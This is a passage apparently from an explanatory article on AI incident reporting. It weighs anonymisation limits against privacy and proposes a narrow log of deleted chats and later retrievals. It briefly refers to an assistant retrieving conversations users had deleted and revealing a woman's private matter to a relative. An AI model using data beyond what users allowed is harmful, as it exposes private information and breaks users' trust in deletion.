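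Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data a company has tried to anonymise. The details in an incident report can also identify someone. The pregnant woman's family would recognise the story of the borrowed tablet, so a public version should say only that a private matter was revealed to a relative. Even the confidential version carries some risk. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted were concerned about leaks from reporting systems and attacks on them.

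A narrower log could avoid much of this. The company could give each chat a random number and record when the user deleted it and whether the assistant retrieved it afterwards. Engineers could then count the people affected without reading any conversations. They could not tell what the assistant had revealed or to whom, so they would still depend on complaints to learn about further loss. The log would also not show whether the company had already used the deleted chats to train the model, in which case they could still influence its answers without being retrieved.
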